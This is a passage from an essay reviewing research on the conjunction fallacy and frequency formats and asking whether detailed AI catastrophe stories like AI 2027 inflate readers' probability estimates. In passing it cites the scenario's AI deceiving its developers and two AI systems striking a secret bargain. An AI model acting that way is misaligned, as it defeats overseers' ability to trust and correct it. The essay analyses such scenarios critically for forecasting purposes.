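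Slowing people down by making them think aloud reduced errors only a little. In the third study, students made an average of 1.8 errors in three judgements about people when they had to think aloud, compared with 2.1 when they worked silently. Thinking aloud made no clear difference to judgements about chips.

### Errors about falling balls

Neither a stereotype nor a story is necessary. In *Broken Physics*, Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2020) showed people short clips of a pink ball falling towards a hole in a field while a cannonball flew across the scene. Each clip stopped before the balls could meet. In one trial, viewers estimated how likely the pink ball was to end up on the grass. In another, they saw the same scene, sometimes mirrored, and estimated how likely it was that the cannonball would hit the pink ball and the pink ball would then end up on the grass.

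On average, the 60 viewers in the first experiment rated the single event 37% likely and the conjunction 45% likely. A second experiment with 180 people found a similar gap of about 7 points. The gap was no different when the question contained the word "then", or when it asked if "both will happen" and named the events in reverse order. In a third experiment with 100 people and three new kinds of scene, the gaps ranged from about 4 to 10 points.

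The design falls between the two usual ones. Each person judged both claims, but with other clips in between, and nobody in the first experiment mentioned noticing a repeat until the researchers asked. Someone who reads an AI scenario in spring and answers a general question about AI risk in autumn is in a similar position. He could contradict himself without ever considering the two claims together.

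The errors about falling balls were modest, and they don't seem to share a cause with the other errors. In follow-up work, people who made large errors about Linda also tended to make large errors about dice, but neither kind of error predicted errors about the physical scenes. Marshall and Meins found only weak links between errors about people and errors about chips. So even if we knew how prone someone was to the Linda error, we would have little idea how they would respond to a story about AI.

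Recent visual experiments point to another cause. In *The conjunction fallacy in perception*, Molnár, Fiser and Koblinger (2026) taught people which colours, shapes and patterns tended to go together, then asked them for probabilities. Errors were as common as in the original studies only when people had to rank many statements at once or remember earlier estimates to stay consistent. They were less common when people judged one conjunction together with one of its parts. These results come from a conference abstract covering 97 people, so they are tentative. If they hold up, part of the high error rate for Linda's list of eight statements comes from the effort of sorting the list, which a person who reads one story and gives one estimate doesn't have to do.

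### From one added detail to a long scenario

Experimenters have studied the fallacy for forty years but have mostly tested a narrow range of cases. Veloz and Sobetska (2024), in *Analyzing the Conjunction Fallacy as a Fact*, reviewed 4,080 articles published up to 2016 that cited the 1983 paper. They found 272 with experiments on probability estimates, but only 37 of those properly reported people's estimates for A, for B and for "A and B". The rest often gave only the percentage of people who broke the rule, not by how much they broke it.

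Those 37 articles contained 416 sets of estimates, and almost none concerned events that people considered less than 10% likely. Many steps in a catastrophe story fall in that range, at least for a sceptic such as Marcus. The Istanbul forecasters' estimates, all below half a percent, are a rare exception, but each forecaster judged only one claim.

Veloz and Sobetska also found only 2 cases out of 416 in which people gave each part less than 50% but the conjunction more than 50%. They pointed out that fiction may produce stronger errors. For example, two strangers' trains both fail, and the strangers fall in love while waiting in the cold. Each event is improbable, but the combination is so familiar from romantic films that it may seem likely. This is close to the worst fear about AI scenarios, that a series of improbable events could feel like the natural course of events. The published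 data don't show whether people make errors that large, because hardly anyone has looked for them.

The experiments also usually added just one detail to a short claim, whereas AI 2027 describes dozens of events. The effect might grow with each detail, level off after the first few, or reverse once the reader reaches a step he can't believe. It can't keep multiplying at the rate found for Poland, because four details that each raised an estimate by a factor of 3.4 would turn 1% into more than 100%. A correction based on one added detail therefore can't simply be repeated for every detail in a long story.

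Tversky and Kahneman also hand-picked the details they added. They wrote Linda's description to fit a feminist, and an invasion of Poland was an obvious reason for the superpowers to break off relations. Some details in AI 2027 resemble these, such as the discovery that Agent-4 has been lying, which makes a later betrayal easier to believe. Others, such as the exact count in the committee vote, do little to explain what follows. Experiments with well-chosen details show that the effect can occur, but not how large it is in a typical story, which mixes both kinds.

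The results from doctors and professional forecasters suggest that the effect is not limited to inexperienced students. But the forecasters in Istanbul had probably never estimated the probability of a break in relations before the experiment, whereas many people who argue about AI have had an estimate for catastrophe in mind for years. Someone who has long put it at 10% is likely to notice if he is about to give one particular catastrophe story 20%. A newcomer who first learns about the subject from AI 2027 has no earlier estimate to check against, so the between-groups results apply more directly to him.

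An AI catastrophe matters far more than a $25 bet, but a reader gains nothing personally by estimating its probability correctly and may wait years to learn whether he was right. The students who bet on the die had money at stake and would see the result within minutes, yet most of them still chose the worse sequence. The importance of the subject therefore probably wouldn't protect readers from the same error, though the experiment doesn't show that they make it.

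A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could randomly assign people to read the race ending, a short summary of it or only the bare claim, and ask each person for one probability. Some of those who read the story could estimate the probability of the bare claim rather than of the whole story. None of the experiments described here did this, so the size of the effect for a story like AI 2027 remains a guess based on experiments about floods, diplomats and bank tellers.

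## Whether the effect survives when people are asked for frequencies

Most of the experiments described so far asked people to judge or rank the probability of statements. Gigerenzer and other critics argue that this way of asking produces much of the error. They prefer to ask for frequencies, as in "Of 100 women like Linda, how many are bank tellers, and how many are bank tellers and active feminists?" Far fewer people then give the second group the higher number. If the critics are right, a reader of an AI story might avoid the error just by thinking in frequencies.

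### Asking how many

Tversky and Kahneman first noticed the effect themselves, with a problem about a health survey of men in British Columbia. They asked 115 students which of two statements about Mr. F., a man from the survey, was more probable: that he had had at least one heart attack, or that he had had at least one and was over 55. Of these students, 58% chose the second. Another 117 students estimated how many of 100 men in the survey fitted each description, and only 25% gave the higher number to men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack.

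In 1988 the psychologist Klaus Fiedler compared the probability and frequency formats on seven problems, including Linda, and then on five. Hertwig and Gigerenzer reviewed his results and ran their own experiments with students in Munich and Salzburg. In their frequency version, students read that 200 women in an opinion poll share Linda's history, then estimate how many are bank tellers, feminists or both. The table shows how many people broke the conjunction rule in each format.

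| Problem | Asked about probability | Asked how many |
|---|---|---|
| Health survey, 1983 | 58% | 25% |
| Fiedler's seven problems, 1988 | 73% | 23% |
| Fiedler's five problems, 1988 | 70% | 25% |
| Linda, 1999 | 88% | 13% |
| Health survey, 1999 | 63% | 13% |
| A problem about the tennis player Boris Becker, 1999 | 58% | 9% |

In another of Hertwig and Gigerenzer's groups, none of 20 students made the error with the frequency version of Linda.

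Asking for frequencies doesn't always reduce the conjunction error much. Jones and colleagues found in 1995 that 85% of people made the error about single cases and 81% made it about frequencies. Hertwig and Gigerenzer couldn't tell from the published report whether the people asked about frequencies had estimated numbers or percentages. The difference may matter, because when Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of the surveyed men fitted each description, 65% of 147 students made the error, a higher rate than for the single Mr. F.

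Part of the drop is also unrelated to frequencies, because people give a ranking in the usual Linda problem but numbers in the frequency version. Hertwig and Valerie Chase had found, with 460 participants, that people broke the rule about 30 percentage points less often when they estimated probabilities than when they ranked them. The whole drop for Linda is about 70 points, so this change could account for nearly half of it.

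### Visible sets or a clearer word

Tversky and Kahneman thought that giving people a specific number of cases helps them see that one set includes another. For example, a student who imagines 100 men can see that the men who have had a heart attack include all those who are over 55 and have had one.

Hertwig and Gigerenzer mostly attributed the improvement to the absence of the word "probable", which in everyday speech can mean "plausible" or "credible". "How many" leaves little room for such readings. When they had students paraphrase the word "frequency", 54 of 55 paraphrases were about numbers, but only 7 of 39 paraphrases of "probability" had a mathematical meaning.

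To separate the two explanations, they varied the features that should make the sets visible. One version described Linda alone and then told students to imagine 200 women like her, and 20% made the error. Another also left out the number 200, and 16% made the error. A third kept the poll of 200 women but said that one of them, Linda, had been picked by chance, and asked for the probability that she was a bank teller. In that version, 67% made the error. Picturing a crowd seems to have helped very little when the question still contained the word "probability".

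With about 25 students in each group, these results can't exclude a modest benefit from the crowd. The health survey is also some evidence against the ambiguity explanation. "What percentage of the men surveyed" doesn't contain the word "probable", and Hertwig and Gigerenzer treated percentage as a mathematical meaning, yet most students got the question wrong. Tversky and Kahneman considered whether those students had misread it as asking what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack. A new group who were asked that question gave an average answer of 59%. The students who made the error had averaged only 45%, so they hadn't simply answered that question instead.

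Errors also fell when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55. The error rate dropped from 65% to 31% when they answered in percentages, and from 25% to 11% when they answered with numbers out of 100. This is easier to explain by the sets becoming more visible than by the wording becoming clearer, because the extra question draws attention to the second set without clarifying any word. Both explanations are probably partly right.

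### When nobody sees both questions

All these error rates come from people who judged both the conjunction and its part. Asking for frequencies reduces the effect much less when each person judges only one of the two.

Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they expected to find in four pages of a novel, or about 2,000 words. Another group estimated the number of seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. Every word of the first kind is also of the second kind, but the median estimate was 13.4 for the first and 4.7 for the second. These questions avoid the ambiguity of the word "probable", and the estimates can be checked by counting words in a novel.

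Hertwig and Gigerenzer repeated the test without the original multiple-choice scale, which had stopped at "16+". When separate groups answered, the median estimate was 300 for the narrower category and 50 for the broader one that contains it. When 31 people answered both questions, the medians were in the correct order, at 150 and 250, and only 26% of people broke the conjunction rule. Asking for frequencies therefore produced a large conjunction effect between groups but a fairly low error rate within one group.

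In 1996 Kahneman and Tversky reported a similar contrast for Linda. Hertwig objected that "bank tellers and active feminists" might mean all the bank tellers plus all the feminists, as "friends and colleagues" does on a guest list. He and Kahneman agreed to test this by experiment, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) compared "bank tellers and feminists" with "bank tellers and are feminists", which is harder to read as two groups added together. Kahneman predicted a conjunction effect with both phrases, and Hertwig predicted none with "and are".

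Each man was right some of the time. The results depended on the number of filler items, extra categories such as "high school teachers" that participants estimated alongside the one being tested. For Linda, both phrases produced an effect with one or five fillers, but only "and" did with none.

Kahneman concluded that comparing categories encourages people to judge by resemblance, while seeing a single category makes them read carefully enough to notice what "and are" rules out. Hertwig pointed out that the estimate for bank tellers was 21.4 out of 100 with no fillers and 14.3 with five, while the estimate for "bank tellers and are feminists" hardly differed. An experimenter could therefore make the effect appear or disappear by choosing the fillers. But the experiments also used different students, at Ohio State and Berkeley, so the fillers may not explain the whole difference.

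### A larger test

In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with 1,032 people recruited online in the United States. They preregistered their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. They randomly assigned people to four groups and used no fillers.

Each person read about Linda and about James, a character from the 2001 experiments. James grew up in a bohemian family, dropped out of college and travelled to Asia to learn crafts. The description fits an artist better than a Republican. The people in each group then estimated one number for each character, and the table gives the averages.

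| Of 100 people like this character, how many are ... | Linda | James |
|---|---|---|
| feminists / artists | 58.4 | 36.2 |
| bank tellers / Republicans | 9.9 | 18.4 |
| both, joined by "and" | 18.8 | 15.2 |
| both, joined by "and are" | 19.6 | 15.6 |

For Linda, the average for "bank tellers and feminists" was nearly twice the average for "bank tellers". The difference was about half a standard deviation (Cohen's *d* = 0.49), which is a medium-sized effect by convention. The ratio between the averages was also larger than in two of the three forecasting questions from 1982, which asked for probabilities. At least for Linda, asking for frequencies doesn't remove the conjunction effect between groups.

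There was no conjunction effect for James. The average for "Republicans and artists" was slightly lower than for "Republicans", as the conjunction rule requires, although the gap could be due to chance.

Changing "and" to "and are" made no detectable difference for either character. Estimates were higher with "and are" by less than one person in 100, whereas Hertwig's explanation implied they would be lower. Chandrashekar and colleagues could rule out any drop larger than about a fifth of a standard deviation. The Linda result also counts against Kahneman's suggested explanation of the 2001 experiments, that people who see a single category notice the restriction in "and are". Participants who saw only the "and are" category still gave it nearly twice the estimate given for bank tellers.

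Chandrashekar and colleagues then asked about Americans in general, without describing Linda. Participants asked about bank tellers estimated, on average, that bank tellers made up 21.5% of women, 9.9% of men and 8.6% of people. These averages can't all be right, because the figure for people has to lie between the figures for women and men. The three questions appeared together, so asking for percentages doesn't guarantee that people think about how the groups fit together. The average estimate for people in general was also higher for "bank tellers and feminists" (11.0%) than for "bank tellers" (8.6%), a small conjunction effect even without the description.

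FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication of the 2001 study and records its outcome as mixed.

### What James does to the warning

The second of the seven warnings is that detail makes a story seem more likely. The case of James is a counterexample, because adding the detail "artist" didn't raise the average estimate, even though "artist" suits him better than "Republican" does.

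Chandrashekar and colleagues suggested that James doesn't seem much like an artist. People estimated that 36 in 100 men like him were artists, and that 58 in 100 women like Linda were feminists. Earlier research had found that conjunction effects are more common when one part of the conjunction seems unlikely and the other likely. The results from 2001 and 2021 fit this pattern fairly well when ordered by the gap between the estimates for the two parts.

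| Character and experiment | Gap between the two parts | Effect with "and"? | Effect with "and are"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| James, 2001, one filler | 12.1 | No | No |
| James, 2021, no fillers | 17.8 | No | No |
| James, 2001, no fillers | 25.3 | Yes | No |
| Linda, 2001, no fillers | 26.3 | Yes | No |
| Linda, 2001, one filler | 33.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Linda, 2001, five fillers | 33.6 | Yes | Yes |
| James, 2001, five fillers | 34.4 | Yes | Yes |
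| Linda, 2021, no fillers | 48.6 | Yes | Yes |

Eight comparisons are too few to support so neat a pattern. The pattern is also partly an artifact, because when a group happens to give a low number for bank tellers, the gap widens and a conjunction effect becomes more likely. Still, it accounts for the James result without requiring the Linda result to be a fluke, and it fits the results better than the number of fillers does.

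If the pattern is real, the error isn't a general weakness for detail, and we can partly predict when it will occur. A critic who says "remember Linda" about an AI story then has to show that the story is more like Linda than like James. For a reader who gives AI catastrophe a 2% chance but fully expects some company to catch its AI lying, the deception in AI 2027 resembles "feminist", a likely detail attached to an unlikely claim. For a reader who already gives catastrophe 50%, the gap between the two probabilities is much smaller. Both readers may find the secret bargain between two AI systems unlikely, and there is little reason to expect it to raise either one's estimate. This suggests that people who are sceptical of AI catastrophe are more exposed to the error than people who already expect it.

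People may have judged James poorly even though they showed no conjunction effect. The averages of 15.2 and 18.4 imply that about 83% of the Republicans like James are artists. But the group asked about artists estimated that only 36% of all men like James are artists, and it would be strange if the Republicans among them were more than twice as likely to be artists. The comparison is rough because these figures come from different people, but it suggests that people can overrate a conjunction considerably without rating it above its parts. An experiment that looks only for a conjunction effect would miss this.

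### Of 1,000 futures that start from today

AI 2027 is a prose account of events that happen once. When people judge both a conjunction and its part, they usually make the most errors on questions about single cases. So even if asking for frequencies eliminated the error, the warning about detailed stories would still apply to ordinary readers, who aren't asked for frequencies. The exception would be a reader who calls the story "probable" but only means that it is plausible, since he may not have an inflated estimate to correct.

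A reader who wanted the cure could ask himself three questions:

- Of 1,000 futures that start from today, in how many does AI cause a catastrophe by 2040?
- In how many do AI systems deceive their developers, whether or not a catastrophe follows?
- In how many does AI cause a catastrophe by 2040 after deceiving its developers?

The middle question uses the same format as the one about men over 55, which cut errors by more than half in the health survey. The number is 1,000 rather than 100 because someone who thinks a story has a 0.3% chance would have to round it to zero out of 100. Marcus would need more than 25 billion futures to expect even one to match the race ending.

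For AI catastrophe stories, it is less clear what people would be counting. A researcher could in principle find 100 women like Linda and ask them about their jobs, but only one future will happen. A reader who imagines 1,000 possible futures has to decide what they share and what varies.

If the 1,000 futures share every physical fact about the world today, they differ only through whatever real randomness there is in nature. If there is none, the futures are identical, and the answer to each question is either 0 or 1,000. The futures could instead share only what the reader knows and differ in everything he is unsure about, such as how hard it is to make AI safe or how a government would react to a warning. This version gives useful answers, but each is just his degree of confidence multiplied by 1,000.

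The rewording might still help, because it makes it easier to see that every future in the third answer is also in the first, and because "how many" is hard to mistake for "how plausible". Hertwig and Gigerenzer's students did well when asked about 200 imaginary women, so the cases apparently don't have to be real. But a future is much harder to picture than a bank teller, and none of these experiments asked about imaginary futures.

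The reader also has to answer both the first question and the third. If he finishes AI 2027 and asks only how many of 1,000 futures go that way, he is in the same position as the people who saw only "bank tellers and feminists", and the frequency format didn't help them. Comparing the story with the bare claim probably matters more than switching from probabilities to frequencies.

Someone estimating how many possible futures match a detailed story cannot commit the conjunction fallacy if they work in stages, counting each new detail only among the futures that matched the earlier ones. All their estimates could still be too high.

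## Whether people misjudge probability or answer another question

On 3 May 2006, a member of SL4, a mailing list for people interested in advanced AI, asked Yudkowsky what he thought of the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Anti-singularity spam*, replied by posting the section on Linda from his unpublished chapter. He added that Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* "includes far, far too many details to be true". He admitted that he ought to pick a particular detail and argue against it, since otherwise anyone could make the same complaint about a physics textbook.

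Richard Loosemore, another member of the list, objected about two hours later. He argued in *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy* (2006) that the people in these experiments might be giving sensible answers to a different question from the one the psychologists had in mind.

In ordinary conversation, he wrote, someone who sees "Linda is a bank teller" next to "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" will probably take the first to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist. A speaker who meant it in the strict logical sense would add that Linda might or might not be a feminist.

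That couldn't explain the flood question, because each group saw only one version. Loosemore suggested that the students asked about a flood didn't think of earthquakes, and gave a low figure because they remembered no ordinary flood that had killed so many people. He suggested that the other students accepted that an earthquake could cause a flood and estimated the chance of a deadly earthquake. He offered this as a possible explanation that would need testing. Only the second half involves answering another question, because a student who forgets about earthquakes has understood the question about floods and given too low an estimate.

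Loosemore also doubted that futurists were making conjunctions. They might be offering "clusters of likely contributing factors", or several partly independent arguments for the same conclusion. Suppose a futurist expects human-level AI by 2045 and mentions cheaper computers, better brain scans and more research money. Each addition makes his claim less probable if he means that all three will happen and lead to AI, but it makes AI more probable if he means that any one of them might be enough. Loosemore had no objection to critics citing the conjunction fallacy against anyone who really had combined probabilities and got them wrong.

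In a message of 25 August, Yudkowsky stood by an earlier reply that called the "and not" reading an "old, old, old alternative hypothesis" that experiments had refuted many times. His chapter draft of 31 August mentions this reading, but the text he posted in May did not. Loosemore may not have prompted the addition, since psychologists had been discussing the reading since the early 1980s. In the draft, Yudkowsky also considered whether students had judged how well each statement would predict Linda's description, instead of how probable the description made each statement. He thought the bet on the mostly green die ruled out both readings.

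The rules of the bet leave little room for reading RGRRR as "RGRRR without a green in front". When Tversky and Kahneman showed students the argument for the shorter sequence, 76% accepted it and switched. Loosemore also chose the longer sequence at first, because he hadn't noticed that the other one was shorter. The die problem shows that people make the error even when the wording is fairly clear, but it doesn't show how many of the students who answered the Linda problem had misread it.

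### A bank teller who is not a feminist

In 1991 the psychologists Dulany and Hilton found that people differed in how they understood "Linda is a bank teller" (reported in Stolarz-Fantino, Fantino and colleagues, *The Conjunction Effect*, 2003). Politzer and Noveck also proposed that year that people may take the statement to mean "Linda is a bank teller and not a feminist". Anyone who understands it that way is right to rank the feminist bank teller as more likely, because Linda's description fits a feminist much better than a non-feminist.

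Experimenters can block this reading by listing "A and not B" as a separate option, so that nobody has a reason to take "A" to mean the same thing. Tentori, Bonini and Osherson (2004), in *The conjunction fallacy*, did so with a question about Scandinavia. They told people that the region has Europe's highest percentage of people with blond hair and blue eyes, and that every combination of hair and eye colour occurs there. They then asked which group would be the most numerous among 100 randomly chosen Scandinavians:

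- blond people
- blond people with blue eyes
- blond people whose eyes are not blue

The first group includes the other two, but 46% of people chose blond hair with blue eyes and about 15% chose blond hair without blue eyes. So 61% made the error, even though the question didn't contain the word "probable" and the "and not" reading made little sense.

Hertwig, Benz and Krauss (2008), in *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and*, asked people to estimate the size of each group instead of picking the largest. Only 17% of their 76 participants, German speakers at a summer camp in Sweden, estimated that the conjunction was larger than at least one of its parts. Hertwig had suggested that people asked for a ranking expect the items not to overlap, like countries in a medal table. In one of his earlier experiments, 84% of people broke the conjunction rule when they ranked groups of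 women like Linda by size.

The camp participants' estimates contain another error, however. On average, they estimated that 39.8 of the 100 Scandinavians had blond hair and blue eyes, and that 29.9 had blond hair without blue eyes. Those two groups together make up everyone with blond hair, so the estimate for blond hair should have been 69.7. It was 55.6. Most participants obeyed the conjunction rule, but their estimates for the two detailed groups still added up to about a quarter more than their estimate for the broader group.

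The order of the questions also matters. Stolarz-Fantino and colleagues asked students about Ralph, a dull and compulsive man who might be a building inspector, play in a heavy-metal band, or both. When students rated the combination last, 31% rated it more likely than at least one of its parts. When they rated it first, 57% did. Someone who reads AI 2027 before considering AI catastrophe in general also meets the more detailed claim first, which is the less favourable order.

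### Bets instead of the word "probable"

Hertwig and Gigerenzer found that few students gave the word "probability" a mathematical meaning when they paraphrased it. Telling people to judge by probability doesn't seem to help. In a 1990 experiment, Stolarz-Fantino and Fantino told students to base their judgements on probability and not simply on intuitive appeal, and 86% still made the error. But this is a weak test of whether students misjudge probability, because a student who thinks "probable" means "plausible" could follow the instruction and give the same answer.

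Asking people to bet avoids the word "probability". In *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy* (2002), Sides, Osherson and colleagues gave people pairs of predictions about public events. In one pair, the shorter prediction was that the percentage of Texas teenagers who smoked would fall by at least 15% before September 1999. The longer one added that the state's cigarette tax would rise by a dollar a pack. Some people marked the prediction they thought likelier, and others marked the one they would like to bet on. People wrongly chose longer predictions as often when betting as when judging likelihood.

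A bettor could still misunderstand what counts as winning. Bonini, Tentori and Osherson, in *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, therefore let people divide money among bets on "A", "A and B" and "A and not B", and reminded them that a bet on two events won only if both happened. With these precautions, people put significantly more money on a conjunction than on "A" in fewer than half of the comparisons.

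The error was much more common by a stricter standard, which counts any money placed on "A and B", because that money would do better on "A". Suppose someone bets $5 on each at the same odds. If both events happen, all $10 wins, but if only A happens, just $5 wins. If he had bet everything on "A", all $10 would have won in both cases. On average, 76% of people put some money on a conjunction. Some of them may have been spreading their money around, as people do at a racecourse, without thinking the conjunction was more probable.

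Offering people money for correct answers slightly reduces the conjunction fallacy. *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments* (Yechiam and Zeif, 2023) combined studies with 3,276 participants. On average, 45% answered correctly without a reward and 55% with one. The standardized effect was small (*d* = 0.19), which helps explain why most of the individual studies had found no significant difference. Larger rewards worked no better than smaller ones.

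A single study can easily miss such an effect, as one experiment by Stolarz-Fantino and colleagues shows. They gave the Ralph problem to 251 students under four sets of instructions.

| What students were told | Students who made the error |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 44% |
| The question has a correct answer | 24% |
| It has a correct answer, and everyone enters a $35 lottery | 45% |
| It has a correct answer, and only those who find it enter the lottery | 37% |

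The differences could be due to chance. In a second experiment, telling students that there was a correct answer made almost no difference.

These results are evidence against the idea that people get the Linda problem wrong mainly because they aren't trying, but they can't show whether people misread it. Someone who thinks "bank teller" means "bank teller and not a feminist" will give the same answer whether or not a correct answer earns $35, because they believe theirs is correct.

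### What people take "and" to mean

Hertwig had already suggested that some people take "bank tellers and active feminists" to mean everyone in either group. He and his colleagues tested this by asking three groups to estimate how many of 100 women like Linda fit a description. The average estimates were 7.1 for "bank tellers", 8.4 for "feminist bank tellers" and 21.8 for "bank tellers and active feminists". The researchers then showed people two overlapping circles and asked them to shade the part they had just estimated. Of the 59 people asked about "bank tellers and active feminists", 14 shaded both circles completely, and their estimates averaged 59.1. The other 45 shaded the overlap, and their estimates averaged 10.2, which wasn't significantly higher than the estimate for bank tellers. So about a quarter of the group accounted for nearly all of the conjunction effect.

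In *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*, Tentori and Crupi (2011) repeated the shading procedure in two experiments and reported results that contradicted those findings. A large online study by Chandrashekar and colleagues also found that a less ambiguous wording made no difference. The "or" reading hardly matters for stories anyway, because nobody who reads that China steals a model and a committee votes to carry on thinks the author is predicting only one of the two.

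A reader could more easily take "and" to mean "and as a result". Hertwig and colleagues tested this with a German version of the tobacco question. They asked 80 students which was more probable, a fall of at least 15% in the share of teenagers who smoke, or a tax rise and such a fall. The students then chose the wording that best expressed how they had understood the longer statement. Some chose the original "and", and others chose "and then", "and therefore" or a version that called the tax rise the cause. The published counts give these error rates:

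| How students understood "and" | Chose the tax rise and the fall | Chose the fall alone | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simply as "and" | 29 | 14 | 67% |
| As a sequence or a cause | 35 | 2 | 95% |

Hertwig and colleagues concluded that earlier studies had greatly exaggerated the number of genuine errors, because 35 of the 64 students who broke the conjunction rule had taken "and" to mean more than logical conjunction. But two thirds of the students who took "and" to mean only logical conjunction also broke the rule.

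A causal reading doesn't by itself justify the others' answer, either. "The tax rises and therefore smoking falls" can't be more probable than "smoking falls", because it requires smoking to fall. It is an even stronger claim than the version with "and". The students' answer makes sense only if they took the tax rise for granted and judged how probable the fall would then be. They would then have estimated P(B given A), which can be higher than P(B), but the question asked for P(A and B).

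To test this, Hertwig and colleagues asked 49 students for the probability of the tax rise and the fall together, and asked another 49 to assume the tax rise and estimate the probability of the fall. The averages were 26.1% and 27%. On a second topic, dental insurance, they were 59.6% and 59.1%. The two groups may well have been answering the same question. But the averages would also be close if students thought the tax rise almost certain, or if they understood the question but forgot to allow for the chance that the tax wouldn't rise.

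Tentori and colleagues had already replied that using the conditional probability in this way "merely indicates the reasoner's path to fallacy". Hertwig and colleagues disagreed, arguing that people who read such a sentence causally understand it as speakers normally intend. Both points seem right. The students may have understood the sentence sensibly, but their 26% would be too high as the probability of the whole sequence.

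### Details that stay on the subject

People may also choose an answer because it fits what the question seems to be about. In an experiment that Tentori and colleagues published in 2013, people read that O. has a degree in violin performance. They then chose the most probable of three statements: O. is an expert mountaineer, O. is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons, or O. is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella. People thought O. more likely to own an umbrella than to give music lessons. Yet of those who wrongly chose one of the two longer statements, 83% chose the one with music lessons, according to *What can the conjunction fallacy tell us about human reasoning?* (2020), a review that defends Tentori's explanation. On that explanation, the error depends on how strongly the violin degree supports the added detail, not on how probable the detail is.

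*The conjunction fallacy* (2025), by Chung, Dorst, Mandelkern and a fourth co-author, points out another difference between the two details: music lessons are relevant to a violin degree, and an umbrella is not. In two experiments, more people made the error when the added detail was made relevant, though it was no more or less probable or well supported than before.

Relevance could have this effect in two ways. People might correctly believe that the shorter statement is more probable but choose the longer one because it seems a more helpful reply. Or a relevant detail might make the longer statement feel more probable. People have misjudged a probability only in the second case, and a higher error rate doesn't show which case occurred. The Scandinavian question has the same weakness, because its opening sentence is about people with both blond hair and blue eyes.

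Almost every detail in an AI story is relevant in this sense, because writers leave out irrelevant details such as umbrellas. But people in the violin experiment saw all three options together, so the experiments don't show that relevance would raise the estimate of someone who reads a single story.

Two writers of fiction independently suggested to Stolarz-Fantino and colleagues that a fuller statement might seem more credible because it is more informative. If so, adding a third fact should make a statement seem even more likely. But students rated combinations of three facts as less likely than combinations of two, although they tended to rate them as more likely than one of the separate facts. This is weak evidence that the effect doesn't keep growing as a story gets longer.

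### What a reader of one story has judged

The "and not" reading can't explain why a person who sees only a detailed story gives it a high estimate, because that reading depends on the contrast between two statements. The many experiments that allow for it therefore help to explain why 85% of participants got the Linda problem wrong, but they have no bearing on the between-groups results, in which each person saw only one statement.

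Someone who sees only the story may take its earlier steps for granted when judging the ending. A reader who follows AI 2027 to the race ending has spent an hour imagining a world in which Agent-4 lies and the committee lets it carry on. If he says there is a 40% chance that humanity loses control, he may mean 40% once those things have happened. In that case, if he gives the earlier events a 5% chance, his probability for the whole sequence is 2%. Asking him how likely the whole sequence is, starting from today, would reveal the difference.

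The same misreading might account for the best evidence about forecasters. In Istanbul, one group's average estimate was 0.14% for a break in relations between the superpowers, and a second group's was 0.47% for an invasion of Poland and a break. A minority of the second group could have raised its average by taking the invasion for granted, although 0.47% looks much too low for the whole group to have done so. If 28% assumed the invasion and answered 10%, while the rest answered 0.14%, the geometric mean would be about 0.46%, so the published averages don't rule out this explanation.

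The forecasters chose percentages, so they are unlikely to have meant only that the events were plausible. Most readers of AI stories never give a percentage. Someone who calls AI 2027 "frighteningly plausible" may mean that the story is consistent, that he can't find the step where it fails, or that he no longer thinks catastrophe impossible. He can hold any of these views and still think the race ending has one chance in 10,000 of happening. Advice to divide his estimate by four doesn't apply, because he hasn't made one.

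The simplest sign that a reader has judged a probability is that he gives a number and treats it as a probability. We can check whether he does by asking how likely he thinks each ending of AI 2027 is. He can find the race ending and the slowdown ending equally and highly plausible, but they exclude each other, so their probabilities can't both be 70%. If he gives each ending 70%, he is rating how well the story is told instead of how likely it is.

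Bets on extinction are harder to arrange, but a sceptic can make one possible by paying first. Suppose the sceptic gives a worried reader $100 now, and the reader agrees to pay back $200 in 2040 if AI has caused no catastrophe by then. Ignoring interest and other uses of the money, the reader expects to gain on average only if he puts the chance of catastrophe above 50%. Signing would show that he means something by "probable", but only about catastrophe in general. To learn what he thinks of a particular story, the sceptic would have to offer bets on its earlier steps, such as whether China steals a leading company's model in 2027.

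Decisions are also evidence of how likely people think something is, though they usually show only the minimum probability a person assigns. If a reader pays $100 for something that would certainly prevent a $10,000 loss, and he cares only about the average result, he must put the chance of that loss at 1% or more. That minimum can be low. Drivers wear seat belts without expecting to crash, and a reader who gives up his job to work on AI safety after finishing AI 2027 may likewise think a catastrophe quite improbable but harmful enough to justify the change. His decision is evidence that he takes the danger seriously, but not that the story has made him overestimate how likely its events are.

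## Why detail persuades, and when it should

Even if reading a detailed story raises people's estimates, they don't necessarily have reason to lower them again. The conjunction rule can show that two estimates are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong. That depends on why detail persuades people and whether it has taught them anything.

### Raising the bare claim

Amos Tversky returned to this problem with the psychologist Derek Koehler in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. "Death from an accident" covers the same deaths as "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident", but people generally give the longer description a higher probability. Tversky and Koehler called listing the possibilities in this way "unpacking".

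In their theory, someone who judges a claim H against an alternative A compares the support for each, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind:

Judged probability of H = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

Unpacking a claim brings more evidence for it to mind. The table uses invented support values to show how this might work for a reader judging how likely AI catastrophe is.

| What the reader has unpacked | Support for catastrophe | Support for no catastrophe | Judged probability of catastrophe |
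|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| Several routes to catastrophe | 3 | 19 | 14% |
| Both sides | 3 | 38 | 7% |

If the reader gave the bare claim 5% only because he hadn't thought of some routes to catastrophe, that estimate was too low. If he then reads AI 2027 and gives its race ending 8%, the better correction may be to raise the 5%. Loosemore made much the same point about the students who didn't think of earthquakes when they estimated the chance of a flood.

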